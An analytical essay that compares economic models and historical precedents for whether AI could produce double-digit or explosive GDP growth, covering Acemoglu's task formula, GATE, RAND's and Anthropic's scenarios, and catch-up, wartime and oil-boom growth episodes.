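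Their other reason is that computers' share of total income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below one would produce such a fall. But computers' share also depends on how many new tasks they take over, and from 1950 to 2000 investment in equipment and software rose as a share of GDP. The trend supports a value below one but isn't enough to tell whether it is 0.3 or 0.7.

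In the table above, the economy can only double at one end of that range but can grow 43-fold at the other. The estimates also come from decades in which firms automated tasks slowly. Firms with many years to redesign their work around cheap AI might find substitutes that do not appear in these data, or they might find the last few tasks harder to do without than the earlier ones.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu makes the bolder claim that automation could raise output tenfold or a hundredfold even if AI could never do 25 percent of tasks. By the formula above, a tenfold rise requires an elasticity of at least 0.4, and a hundredfold rise at least 0.7, even if every displaced worker moves into the remaining tasks. His claim is therefore possible, but only with an elasticity above Jones and Tonetti's.

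### Can innovation target the weak links?

Jones and Tonetti's model has one stock of ideas, and a new idea helps machines at every task they can do. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that companies would have enormous incentives to direct research at whichever tasks were holding back the rest. Besiroglu makes the same argument about physical work. If AI made office work cheap, construction and manufacturing would become relatively expensive, and investors would put money into robots.

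Clancy replies that this incentive has always existed. Over the 20th century, wages rose, research spending grew and firms automated a lot of work, yet US growth stayed near 2 percent. Besiroglu thinks AI is different because a system that can do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once, whereas earlier machines each automated a small part of production and often required costly changes elsewhere. Engineers also had to design each of those machines, while developers can improve AI partly by buying more computing power.

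History shows that an incentive to automate is not enough by itself to speed up growth, but it contains no example of a machine as general as the one Besiroglu has in mind. Clancy and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Clancy gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance and Besiroglu 65 percent.

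Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", a kind of capital that firms can multiply quickly. These would raise the limit only if they could do the tasks that currently constrain the rest. Jones and Tonetti already let capital replace people completely at any task where it is productive enough, so the disagreement is about how soon that happens.

A more promising suggestion is that people and machines could share the remaining tasks. If AI lets a nurse or electrician do twice as much, the limit doubles too. If it improves people's performance at every remaining task by 5 percent a year, output can grow 5 percent a year indefinitely, instead of the 0.5 percent in Jones and Tonetti's model.

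### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. They write that a textbook model with innocuous-looking parameters can produce an AI-driven explosion. But they argue that double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
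3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, causing explosive technological growth.

### Adoption and regulation

Moll and Imas expect AI to affect GDP with "long and variable lags", a phrase they borrow from Milton Friedman's work on monetary policy. Lags matter because much of the gain from automation is a one-time rise in the level of output, so the growth rate depends on how long that rise takes. A fivefold rise averages 10 percent or more a year only if it takes less than 17 years, and a doubling only if it takes less than about seven. If firms need 30 years to reorganize, the fivefold rise averages only 5.5 percent a year.

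Adoption often starts slowly, speeds up and then slows. Growth could therefore exceed 10 percent for a few years in the middle, even if its average over the whole period was lower.

Regulation, like technical difficulty, can keep tasks from being automated. A law that requires a doctor to approve every prescription leaves that task with people, however good AI becomes at it. When tasks are strong complements, a few such rules in essential industries could hold back much more output than the tasks themselves cost.

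Davidson replies that one permissive country would be enough. Suppose one country grew 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew 3 percent. If that country started with 10 percent of world output, world growth would pass 10 percent after about five years. If it started with 1 percent, this would take about 15 years, roughly all of Moll and Imas's period. Even a large country would need chips and materials, which other governments could refuse to export.

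### Human services and messy jobs

If people spend a shrinking share of their income on what machines make, growth slows through the Baumol effect. Moll and Imas list several things people spend money on that could be hard to automate, including "messy jobs" and "relational goods", whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. Jones and Tonetti's examples include looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sports.

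Robots could eventually do the rewiring. If people initially do 20 percent of tasks, measured by cost, and robots come to do half of those, the limit rises from 5 to 10 when *σ* is 0.5, but only from 2.0 to 2.7 when *σ* is 0.3. Better robots may help much less with services that customers want a human being to provide.

The economist Samuel Hammond thinks that as people get richer, they will keep paying for human service even where it isn't essential. His *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) uses baristas as an example. Machines can already pour coffee, yet the average Starbucks barista in Washington earned $17.47 an hour plus tips.

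The example shows that such jobs can survive automation, but not that they will take up enough spending to hold growth below 10 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that a preference for human-made goods would have to cover an implausibly large share of spending, but this argument is weaker if elasticities are low. With the supply of human services fixed, an 11 percent share is enough to keep average growth over ten years below 10 percent at *σ* = 0.3, while at *σ* = 0.5 the share has to be 39 percent. New goods that only people can provide could also raise the share over time.

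### Land, energy and materials

Scarce physical inputs limit growth in the same way. A fixed input with a small share of costs is a minor obstacle to a decade of 10 percent growth but a serious one to explosive growth. Suppose an input that accounts for 5 percent of costs cannot grow, and *σ* is 0.5. Total output can still grow 10 percent a year for ten years if all other inputs grow 11 percent a year, but 30 percent growth would require them to grow 45 percent a year. If *σ* is 0.3, 10 percent growth requires all other inputs to grow about 13 percent a year, and ten years of 30 percent growth is impossible.

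Hammond quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that even a century of 3.5 percent growth would multiply world output about thirtyfold. Morris thinks the world does not have enough of the resources it currently uses to produce that much. Output would reach the same level in 36 years at 10 percent growth and in 13 years at 30 percent, leaving much less time to find substitutes.

Supplies of energy and materials can grow, so within 15 years the main question is how quickly suppliers can expand. If energy use per unit of output stayed constant, ten years of 10 percent annual growth would require 2.6 times as much energy. Robots could help build power stations and mines, but they also need energy and materials, and they cannot increase the amount of land in a given place, such as central London. But better software and services might need fewer resources per dollar of output, so energy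 use need not grow as fast as GDP.

### Who buys the output?

If AI replaces workers, they may no longer have enough income to buy what it produces. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes Martin Ford's version of this argument, in which the people who rely on jobs for income are also the customers. Imas noticed that all the growth forecasts in one large collection were positive, and he did not see an AI-driven collapse in demand in the papers behind them.

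A simple example shows how demand could fall short. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it, while owners of capital earn 40 and spend half. Consumption is 80, so firms can sell everything if investment is 20. Now suppose AI halves wages to 30 and owners earn the other 70. Consumption falls to 65, so some output will go unsold unless investment rises to 35.

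Investment counts as demand, and very fast growth would need a lot of it. By the previous section's formula, an economy that invests 35 percent of its output can grow 12.5 percent a year if its capital is worth two years of output, and 6.7 percent if it is worth three. Higher saving could therefore fund faster growth instead of causing a slump. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports on a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania, in which annual growth is 11.7 or 2.2 percent depending on how saving responds to automation.

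But firms invest only if they expect to sell the extra output eventually. Hammond argues that if owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse, leaving wasted investment like China's ghost cities. He thinks a general shortage of buyers can be temporary, because governments and central banks can raise demand. Governments could also tax capital and give the money to people who would spend it. Weak demand could delay double-digit growth or cut it short if governments responded badly, but unlike unautomated tasks, it does not impose a fixed limit.

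### Cyber incidents

A single cyberattack that destroyed 2 percent of a year's output would barely affect growth over a decade. Attacks that destroyed the same share of output every year would lower the level of output but not its growth rate. To reduce growth from 15 to 10 percent a year, attacks would have to remove another 4.3 percent of output every year, on top of earlier losses. After ten years, output would be 36 percent lower than without the attacks.

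Jones warns that someone could use AI to hack the financial system, and that damage to one weak link can cause large losses. If an attack cut the output of a task that normally made up 5 percent of costs by 90 percent, total output would fall by 31 percent when *σ* is 0.5 and by 65 percent when it is 0.3. But output would recover quickly unless the damage lasted. Cyber incidents could easily sharply reduce growth in one year, but they are a less convincing reason to expect low growth for 15 years.

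### Automated research

Research has weak links too. Jones notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Benjamin Jones, quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, similarly says that as technology gets better, people struggle more with what it cannot do.

In the model behind the World Commerce Review column, automating a task in computer hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. If the hardware industry's gains spread to other fields, explosive growth would not require AI to automate all research equally.

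Moll and Imas overstate their case when they say that double-digit growth requires explosive technological growth. Cheap AI workers that needed little other capital, or a large level effect from partial automation, could produce a decade of double-digit growth without it.

The other assumptions are not independent either. Better robots would speed up automation, reduce the number of messy jobs and help to build power stations, so the first two assumptions could hold or fail together. Five independent assumptions would have a 33 percent chance of all holding if each were 80 percent likely, and an 8 percent chance if each were 60 percent likely. Positive correlation would raise these chances, and dropping the requirement for explosive technology would raise them further. Moll and Imas's conclusion that double-digit growth is "extremely unlikely" therefore depends on how unlikely the individual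 assumptions are, above all fast automation across the whole economy, and not on how many there are.

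## Calibrated models and their growth figures

Economists who put numbers into these theories have produced estimates ranging from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to world output growth of more than 30 percent a year. Part of the gap exists because the lowest figures are gains in TFP averaged over a decade, while the highest are growth rates of total output in a single year.

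### Acemoglu's task formula

The best-known low estimate is for US TFP over ten years. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a cheaper task raises total productivity by the cost saving times the task's share of GDP. This gives

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those profitable to hand to AI × labour cost saving × labour share of costs

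Acemoglu's four inputs are as follows:

- **Exposure, 20 percent.** Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate more than 19,000 work tasks. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities, and he weights occupations by their wages.
- **Profitability, 23 percent.** This figure comes from a study of computer vision. Acemoglu applies it to all AI because he had no other estimate.
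- **Labour saving, 27 percent.** In one experiment, people using ChatGPT-3.5 wrote short business documents 40 percent faster. In another, customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved problems 14 percent faster. Acemoglu takes the average.
- **Labour share, 53.5 percent.** This is labour's share of costs in the industries where the exposed tasks are.

The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, a gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Some summaries give 0.71 percent, which comes from the April 2024 draft and matches the formula with a labour share of 0.57. That draft's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

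GDP rises more than TFP because firms also invest more. Acemoglu puts the GDP gain at 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years, or up to 1.56 percent if firms invest as heavily as they did after earlier automation. He thinks even these figures may be too high, since both experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. If the savings on harder tasks are much smaller, his estimate of the TFP gain falls to 0.53 percent.

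The estimate depends heavily on early evidence. Including a third experiment, in which programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a task 56 percent faster, would raise the gain to 0.89 percent, but Acemoglu left it out of his main figure because the task suited the tool unusually well. He also left out AI's effect on scientific research, which he thought was unlikely to be large within ten years.

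The formula could hardly produce double-digit growth, whatever the inputs. If AI did every task for free, the TFP gain would be 53.5 percent, or 4.4 percent a year for ten years. Ordinary TFP growth of about 1 percent a year would bring the total to about 5.4 percent, still below the 6 percent a year that 10 percent output growth requires at today's capital share. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so a low result from it is poor evidence against a very large change.

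### Aghion and Bunel's larger inputs

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and get a gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
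| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements compound. In proportional terms, the first two rows account for about four fifths of the gap.

In Aghion and Bunel's result, AI still adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They also estimate the gain separately by comparing AI with past technologies. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, reports this estimate as 0.8 points a year if AI resembles the digital wave in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 points if it resembles electrification in Europe in the 1920s.

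Most of the other estimates Cunningham lists are of similar size. The OECD estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to US TFP growth, the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates a 1.5 percent rise in US GDP by 2035, and Goldman Sachs estimates an extra 1.5 points a year of US labour productivity growth. His "annual excess growth" column also contains entries of 18 and 30 percent, but these are rates of total output growth from models in which AI eventually does everything, so they are not comparable with the other entries.

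### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy from 2025 onwards. Acemoglu takes the amount of automation as given, while GATE calculates it from investment:

1. An imaginary planner, who wants people to consume as much as possible over time, divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research into better chips and software.
2. Chips and research produce "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software.
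3. The compute that goes into the largest AI model determines which tasks AI can do. Past a threshold, each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do every task.
4. The planner uses the rest of the compute to run AI systems. Dividing it by the compute each task needs gives the number of "digital workers" at that task.
5. Human and digital workers produce output together with capital, and the planner invests part of that output again.

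The tasks are complements, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. The model includes the costs of expanding the capital stock quickly but no TFP growth, so its growth comes from increasing the number of workers and machines.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, gross world product can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Both worked on the model and had expected unautomated tasks to hold growth back more.

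These growth rates depend on automation continuing. If it stopped at 30 percent of tasks, output could rise to only about 2.5 times its starting level under the previous section's formula, even with displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks. At 20 percent growth a year, output would reach that limit in five years. Growth in GATE is fast at 30 percent automation because AI is quickly taking over more tasks at that point.

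The model has three optional settings that slow growth. In the first, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so do less of it. In the second, investors think there is an even chance that automation will never get past 30 percent of tasks. In the third, workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other tasks. With all three on, GWP still grows 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation.

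These results require enormous investment. The planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, or 24 percent of GWP. Potlogea and Ho explain that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation sooner is worth a great deal of money. For comparison, they cite OpenAI's Stargate project, a $500 billion commitment. Adding the research and investor settings lowers the optimal figure to about 15 percent of GWP, still far above actual spending.

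They interpret the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may see something the model leaves out. In either case, the timing of GATE's growth cannot be a forecast for the actual world, because spending on this scale did not happen. Slower investment slows automation and therefore lowers growth at each stage of it.

Potlogea and Ho call the default result of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and say the model is for qualitative insights. They note that it omits delays in adopting AI, separate treatment of robots and market power, all of which could slow growth. It also omits automation of research outside AI and rapid self-improvement of AI software, which could speed growth up. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE paper, wrote in a comment quoted by Cunningham that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30 percent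 over the next ten years.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is unreasonable to be nearly certain either that explosive growth is impossible or that it will happen.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In a 2024 paper, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by how much computation they need. In their model, AI can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. Some tasks always remain for people if human work has no maximum complexity, but if there is a maximum, AI eventually reaches it and the economy becomes the AK economy described earlier, in which machines multiply without workers.

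According to Cunningham, output growth rises to about 18 percent a year if AI reaches full automation within 20 years. If it takes five years, growth rises to 19 percent a year, which doubles output every four years. The two rates are close because faster automation mainly changes when the economy reaches AK growth.

According to Acemoglu, the same paper projects that GDP would double over ten years in the 20-year scenario and quadruple in the five-year scenario. Growth over that first decade would therefore average 7.2 percent a year in the 20-year scenario and 14.9 percent in the five-year one, so only the five-year scenario would produce double-digit average growth. The 18 percent figure is not an average over the coming years.

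### RAND's tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the policy research organization RAND, presents a model in which growth is usually in single digits even when AI agents can replace people in every kind of work. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only helps people, with an "Agent World", where AI agents can also work on their own in production and research. The model measures output as real GDP from 2025 to 2045. Most of the data are for the United States, but the model is meant to represent advanced economies in general.

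Many of the inputs are unknown, so Sytsma draws them at random from wide ranges and runs the model 1,000 times. GDP grows by an average of 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent in Tool World, and 5.8 percent in Agent World, where the median is 4.6 percent.

The mean is higher because AI takes off in a small number of runs. These runs also explain the report's headline finding that Agent World's economy is on average 3.6 times as large as Tool World's in 2045. At the median growth rates, it is about 1.65 times as large.

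Growth is slow in most runs because compute supports too few agents. The most important input is the number of full-time AI workers that a unit of computing hardware can run, and Sytsma's range for it spans a factor of 1,000. The next most important inputs are the share of GDP spent on new computing hardware, which ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent, and agents' research ability. The report gives the upper limit for research ability as ten times a human's in the text and twenty times in a table.

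Sytsma grades each input by the strength of its evidence, calling the capital share and ordinary depreciation "well-established" and the number of AI workers per unit of hardware "highly speculative". The mean of 5.8 percent therefore mostly reflects the ranges Sytsma chose for the inputs, and running the model 1,000 times does not make it a probability forecast.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

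Korinek, Jones and colleagues present the most detailed recent model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published through the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. The model covers the United States only up to the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios, which they say are not predictions, and attach no probabilities to them.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who hold management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62 percent of employment, and AI can affect only their tasks. Other workers, such as electricians and construction workers, benefit indirectly because their work becomes scarce relative to cognitive work.

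| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Share of labour tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people actually do with AI or hand to it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
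| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the path without AI | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, GDP would grow 2 percent a year. The explorer that accompanies the paper, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, puts 2030 GDP at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion in the three scenarios, at 2025 prices.

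The TFP results come from nearly the same formula as Acemoglu's. In the substantial scenario, AI does 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of labour tasks. A productivity gain of 57 percent is 0.45 in natural logarithms, and labour's share of income is 0.6, so TFP rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 3.2 percent. The model's exact equations give slightly less, and a small contribution from faster research brings the total to 3.1 percent.

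GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because automated tasks need capital. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it spends money on machines instead of wages. In the extreme scenario, the rise in the capital stock accounts for more than half of the 32 percent GDP gain. The GDP gain would fall to 21 percent if less new capital were available, and would rise to 43 percent if capital were available without limit at today's return.

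### Why only the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent

Growth depends on how fast AI takes over work during the year, and in the extreme scenario everything speeds up at once. The paper's equations imply these shares of labour tasks done with AI:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
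| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0% | 12% | 30% |

In the extreme scenario, AI takes on another 13 percent of labour tasks during 2029, compared with 5 percent in the substantial scenario and 1 percent in the modest one. In the extreme scenario, AI also becomes more productive at the tasks it already does and almost always replaces the worker, which draws in more capital.

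This is a level effect, though a very large one. In the model, AI can do only cognitive work. If it eventually did all of that work with the same productivity gain as in 2030, and the economy had time to adjust fully, GDP would be about 3.6 times what it would be without AI, according to the paper's equations. At the 2030 growth rate, GDP would reach that multiple in about seven more years. Growth before 2030 is also lower than 15 percent, averaging about 10 percent a year as GDP rises 40 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030.

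The elasticity of substitution, which was so important in the previous section, makes little difference over this period. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. In the extreme scenario with full employment, their equations give a GDP gain of 42 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, 43 percent at 0.5 and 46 percent at 0.7. The differences are small because unautomated tasks limit output severely only when everything else has become many times more abundant, and in this scenario AI slightly more than doubles productivity where it is used.

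### Logarithmic and annual growth rates

The 15.4 percent figure is a logarithmic rate, the change in the natural logarithm of GDP over the year. The equivalent ordinary annual growth rate is *e*^0.154 − 1 = 16.6 percent. In the substantial scenario, where the logarithmic rate is 5.4 percent, the conversion adds only 0.1 percentage points.

The difference between logarithmic and ordinary growth rates helps explain why the published doubling times disagree. Anthropic's explorer gives growth of 15 percent a year and a doubling every 4.5 years. These figures are consistent only if the rate is logarithmic (ln 2 / 0.154 = 4.5), since an economy growing at an ordinary 15 percent doubles in 5.0 years. The paper says income per person would double every five years, but subtracting the model's labour force growth from the logarithmic rate gives 4.6 years, so the paper's figure is loosely rounded.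 In this scenario, a forecast that growth will reach 16 percent would be correct under the ordinary rate but wrong under the published logarithmic rate.

### What the Anthropic model leaves out

The model includes no check on whether the country could afford the investment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock has to grow by about 15 percent a year from mid-2026 to 2030. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of output and loses 5 percent of its value a year. The investment formula in the growth theory section therefore implies investment of roughly two thirds of GDP, compared with about a quarter without AI. In the last year, investment would have to be nearly all of GDP.

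Korinek and colleagues allow for some of this money to come from abroad and do not model how much people save. They acknowledge assuming more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They argue that firms can build computing capacity in a year or two and finance it worldwide. But their capital stock includes much more than computers, and even the version with less new capital requires a 34 percent larger stock by 2030. Growth of 15 percent would be more plausible if the AI that replaces workers needed much less capital than the model assumes.

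The model also leaves out shortages of demand. In the extreme scenario, 11.9 percent of the labour force is unemployed and total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, yet firms in the model can always sell what they produce. The model also omits business cycles, financial crises and government responses.

Other omissions make the modeled growth too slow. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. AI raises research spending only by raising GDP, and new ideas do not make AI better, so the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues treat this increase as a lower bound. Any gains from AI improving itself have to enter through the assumed productivity figures.

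According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed a draft saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### Which inputs explain the spread

The table puts the main results side by side, with the Anthropic model's growth rates converted to ordinary annual rates.

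| Model | Measure | Period or condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Gain in US TFP | Ten years | 0.66% in total |
| Aghion and Bunel | Gain in TFP | Ten years | 6.8% in total |
| Sytsma, tools | Real GDP growth, advanced economies | 2025–2045 | 2.0% a year |
| Sytsma, agents | Real GDP growth, advanced economies | 2025–2045 | 5.8% a year (median 4.6%) |
| Korinek and colleagues | US real GDP growth | Year to the start of 2030 | 2.4%, 5.5% or 16.6% |
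| Korinek and Suh | Output growth | Full automation within 20 years | About 18% a year |
| *GATE*, all three slowing settings | GWP growth | 40% of tasks automated | 12% a year |
| *GATE*, default settings | GWP growth | 30% of tasks automated | Above 20% a year |

Several inputs together explain the spread among the models that use the task formula. TFP grows about thirty times as fast in the extreme Anthropic scenario as in Acemoglu's estimate. The share of tasks AI affects is 2.5 times as large, the share of that work in which AI is in use is 2.6 times as large, and the saving, measured in logarithms, is 2.5 times as large. Most of the remaining difference arises because the gain is spread over six years instead of ten.

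In models where AI can eventually do everything, the important inputs are how soon that happens, how much people invest in computing, and how many AI workers the hardware can run. Economists can observe the investment now, but they cannot yet measure how much computing an AI needs to fully replace a worker, because no AI that can do so across the whole economy is available.

Partial measurements exist for the task formula. The Anthropic model starts from three of them for mid-2026:

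- AI affects 14 percent of labour tasks. This comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI, with use that only assists a worker counting half.
- People do 10 percent of that work with AI. A Census Bureau survey found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, and Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because those firms use it for only some of their work.
- Productivity rises by 35 to 57 percent where AI is in use, a range they chose from field trials and studies of leading firms.

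Together these imply that AI had already raised US TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026, more than a third of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. The estimate is rough because Claude is only one of several AI systems people use at work, and the 10 percent is a judgment based on the survey.

All three scenarios start from the same figures of 14 and 10 percent, so these figures cannot show which scenario the economy is in. The starting productivity gain ranges from 35 percent in the modest scenario to 57 percent in the extreme one, but these values are assumptions, not measurements of the whole economy. Changes over the next year would be more informative. By the start of 2028, the share of labour tasks done with AI should have risen by about half in the modest scenario and more than fivefold in the extreme one. An error in the starting level would matter less to that comparison, as long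 as the measurement method stayed the same.

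## Historical episodes of double-digit growth

Several economies have grown by 10 percent a year or more, although no economy with AI workers exists yet to test these models against. The table lists the best-known periods, using official figures.

| Country | Years | Real GDP growth per year | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1966–70 | 10 to 12% | Catch-up |
| South Korea | 1986–88 | 11 to 13% | Catch-up |
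| China | 2003–07 | 10 to 14% | Catch-up |
| United States | 1941–43 | 17 to 19% | War production |
| Guyana | 2020–24 | 20 to 63% | Oil |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1997 | About 150% | Oil |
| Ireland | 2015 | About 26% | Relocated company assets |

Of these, only the wartime United States was the world's technological frontier.

### Catch-up growth

Japan's growth averaged about 10 percent a year over the 1960s, and China's averaged slightly more from 2001 to 2010. Both decades qualify as double-digit growth if the test is the ten-year average, but not if growth must reach 10 percent every year. Japan's growth fell below 6 percent in 1965, and China's was under 10 percent in four of its ten years.

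These countries started far behind the richest economies. Japanese income per person was about a quarter of the American level in 1955 and about two thirds in 1973, after which growth dropped to around 4 percent a year. Until then, Japanese firms could license or copy methods that already worked elsewhere, whereas firms at the frontier have to invent new ones.

China also had an enormous reserve of labour in farming, which employed about 70 percent of its workers in 1978, half in 2000 and 37 percent in 2010. People usually produced far more in a factory than on a crowded farm, so each worker who switched raised output without any invention. Investment rose from about 38 percent of GDP in 1978 to about 47 percent around 2010. This is close to the 45 percent calculated in the growth theory section for 10 percent growth when capital is worth three years of output, so a country can invest at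 that rate for years.

Extra workers and machines can produce double-digit growth with only modest technological progress. The economist Alwyn Young estimated that South Korea's output outside farming grew 10.3 percent a year from 1966 to 1990, while total factor productivity grew only 1.7 percent a year. This is the best historical support for the argument that cheap AI workers could speed up growth even if research did not. But the new Korean and Chinese workers used machines that foreign firms had already perfected, and they sold much of what they made to richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

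Economists dispute how fast China grew. Local officials have a motive to exaggerate because the government rewards them for meeting growth and investment targets. China's National Bureau of Statistics adjusts for this, and since the mid-2000s its adjustments have averaged about 5 percent of GDP. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether these adjustments were large enough, using local indicators that officials are less likely to manipulate. It estimates that growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year below the official rate, which would make the 2016 economy about 12 percent smaller than reported. It also estimates that the 2016 investment rate was 7 percentage points lower than reported.

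The corrections were roughly accurate until 2008, according to NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*, a summary of the same research. On this evidence, growth was in double digits from 2003 to 2007, but probably not in 2010, when the official figure was 10.6 percent. Young has also questioned the figures for earlier decades. He estimated that firms' understatement of inflation added 2.5 percentage points a year to official growth outside farming between 1978 and 1998.

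China's official growth figures are still disputed now that growth is slower. China reported growth of 5.0 percent for 2025. The Bank of Finland's research institute estimates about one percentage point less, according to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives*, and Rhodium Group's *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025) estimates 2.5 to 3.0 percent. Anyone forecasting Chinese growth therefore needs to specify whose figures will be used to judge the forecast.

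### The United States at war

The official annual series for US real GDP, which begins in 1929, contains five years of double-digit growth. Two of them, 1934 and 1936, came during the recovery from the Depression, and the 12.9 percent growth of 1936 only brought output back to about its 1929 level. The other three were 1941, 1942 and 1943, when output grew 17.7, 18.9 and 17.0 percent. Over those three years it rose 64 percent, to far above its previous peak.

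Some of the extra output came from people who had been out of work. Unemployment fell from almost 15 percent in 1940 to about 2 percent in 1943, and millions of women took paid jobs. An economy near full employment could not add human workers this way, though AI workers would be a new source of labour.

Price controls make the real figures hard to trust. From 1942 the government froze most prices and rationed many goods. If shoppers could not find meat at the official price, or paid extra for it on the black market, the price index missed the increase and real growth was overstated. In 1942 nominal GDP rose 28 percent and the deflator rose 8 percent. True inflation would have had to be about 17 percent, twice the official rate, to bring real growth down to 10 percent. When controls ended in 1946, the index picked up price increases it had missed earlier, so the official 11.6 percent fall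 in real GDP that year probably exaggerates the decline.

Military output is harder to measure, and better price surveys would not solve the problem. Defence took about two fifths of GDP at the peak. The index formula assumes that buyers choose freely at given prices, but the government was the only buyer of bombers and tanks and negotiated the contracts, often agreeing to cover the maker's costs plus a fee. When car factories switched to weapons, statisticians had to decide how many cars a tank was equal to. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in 1992 that consumption per person fell between 1941 and 1943 when measured with better price data.

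Comparing 1929 with 1947 avoids most of these problems because both years fall outside the Depression and the war. Real GDP grew about 3.4 percent a year over those 18 years.

World War II is evidence that firms can reorganize quickly. American manufacturers converted whole industries within about two years, whereas Moll and Imas expect long delays before firms reorganize around AI. But the wartime manufacturers had guaranteed orders from a government that also controlled materials, and most already knew how to run an assembly line. AI adopters would have neither advantage unless governments stepped in.

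### Oil booms

Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, began pumping offshore oil in December 2019. Its real GDP grew more than 40 percent in 2020, while most of the world was in recession, and about 20 percent in 2021. Growth then averaged 47 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, the highest rate in the world, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Guyana* (2025). Output more than tripled in those three years.

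In 2024, Guyana's real oil GDP rose nearly 58 percent and the rest of its economy grew over 13 percent, according to the IMF statement reprinted in Newsroom's *Guyana's economic outlook favourable, Gov't committed to prudent policies* (2025). However, large public building projects contributed to the growth outside oil, and oil revenue helps pay for those projects.

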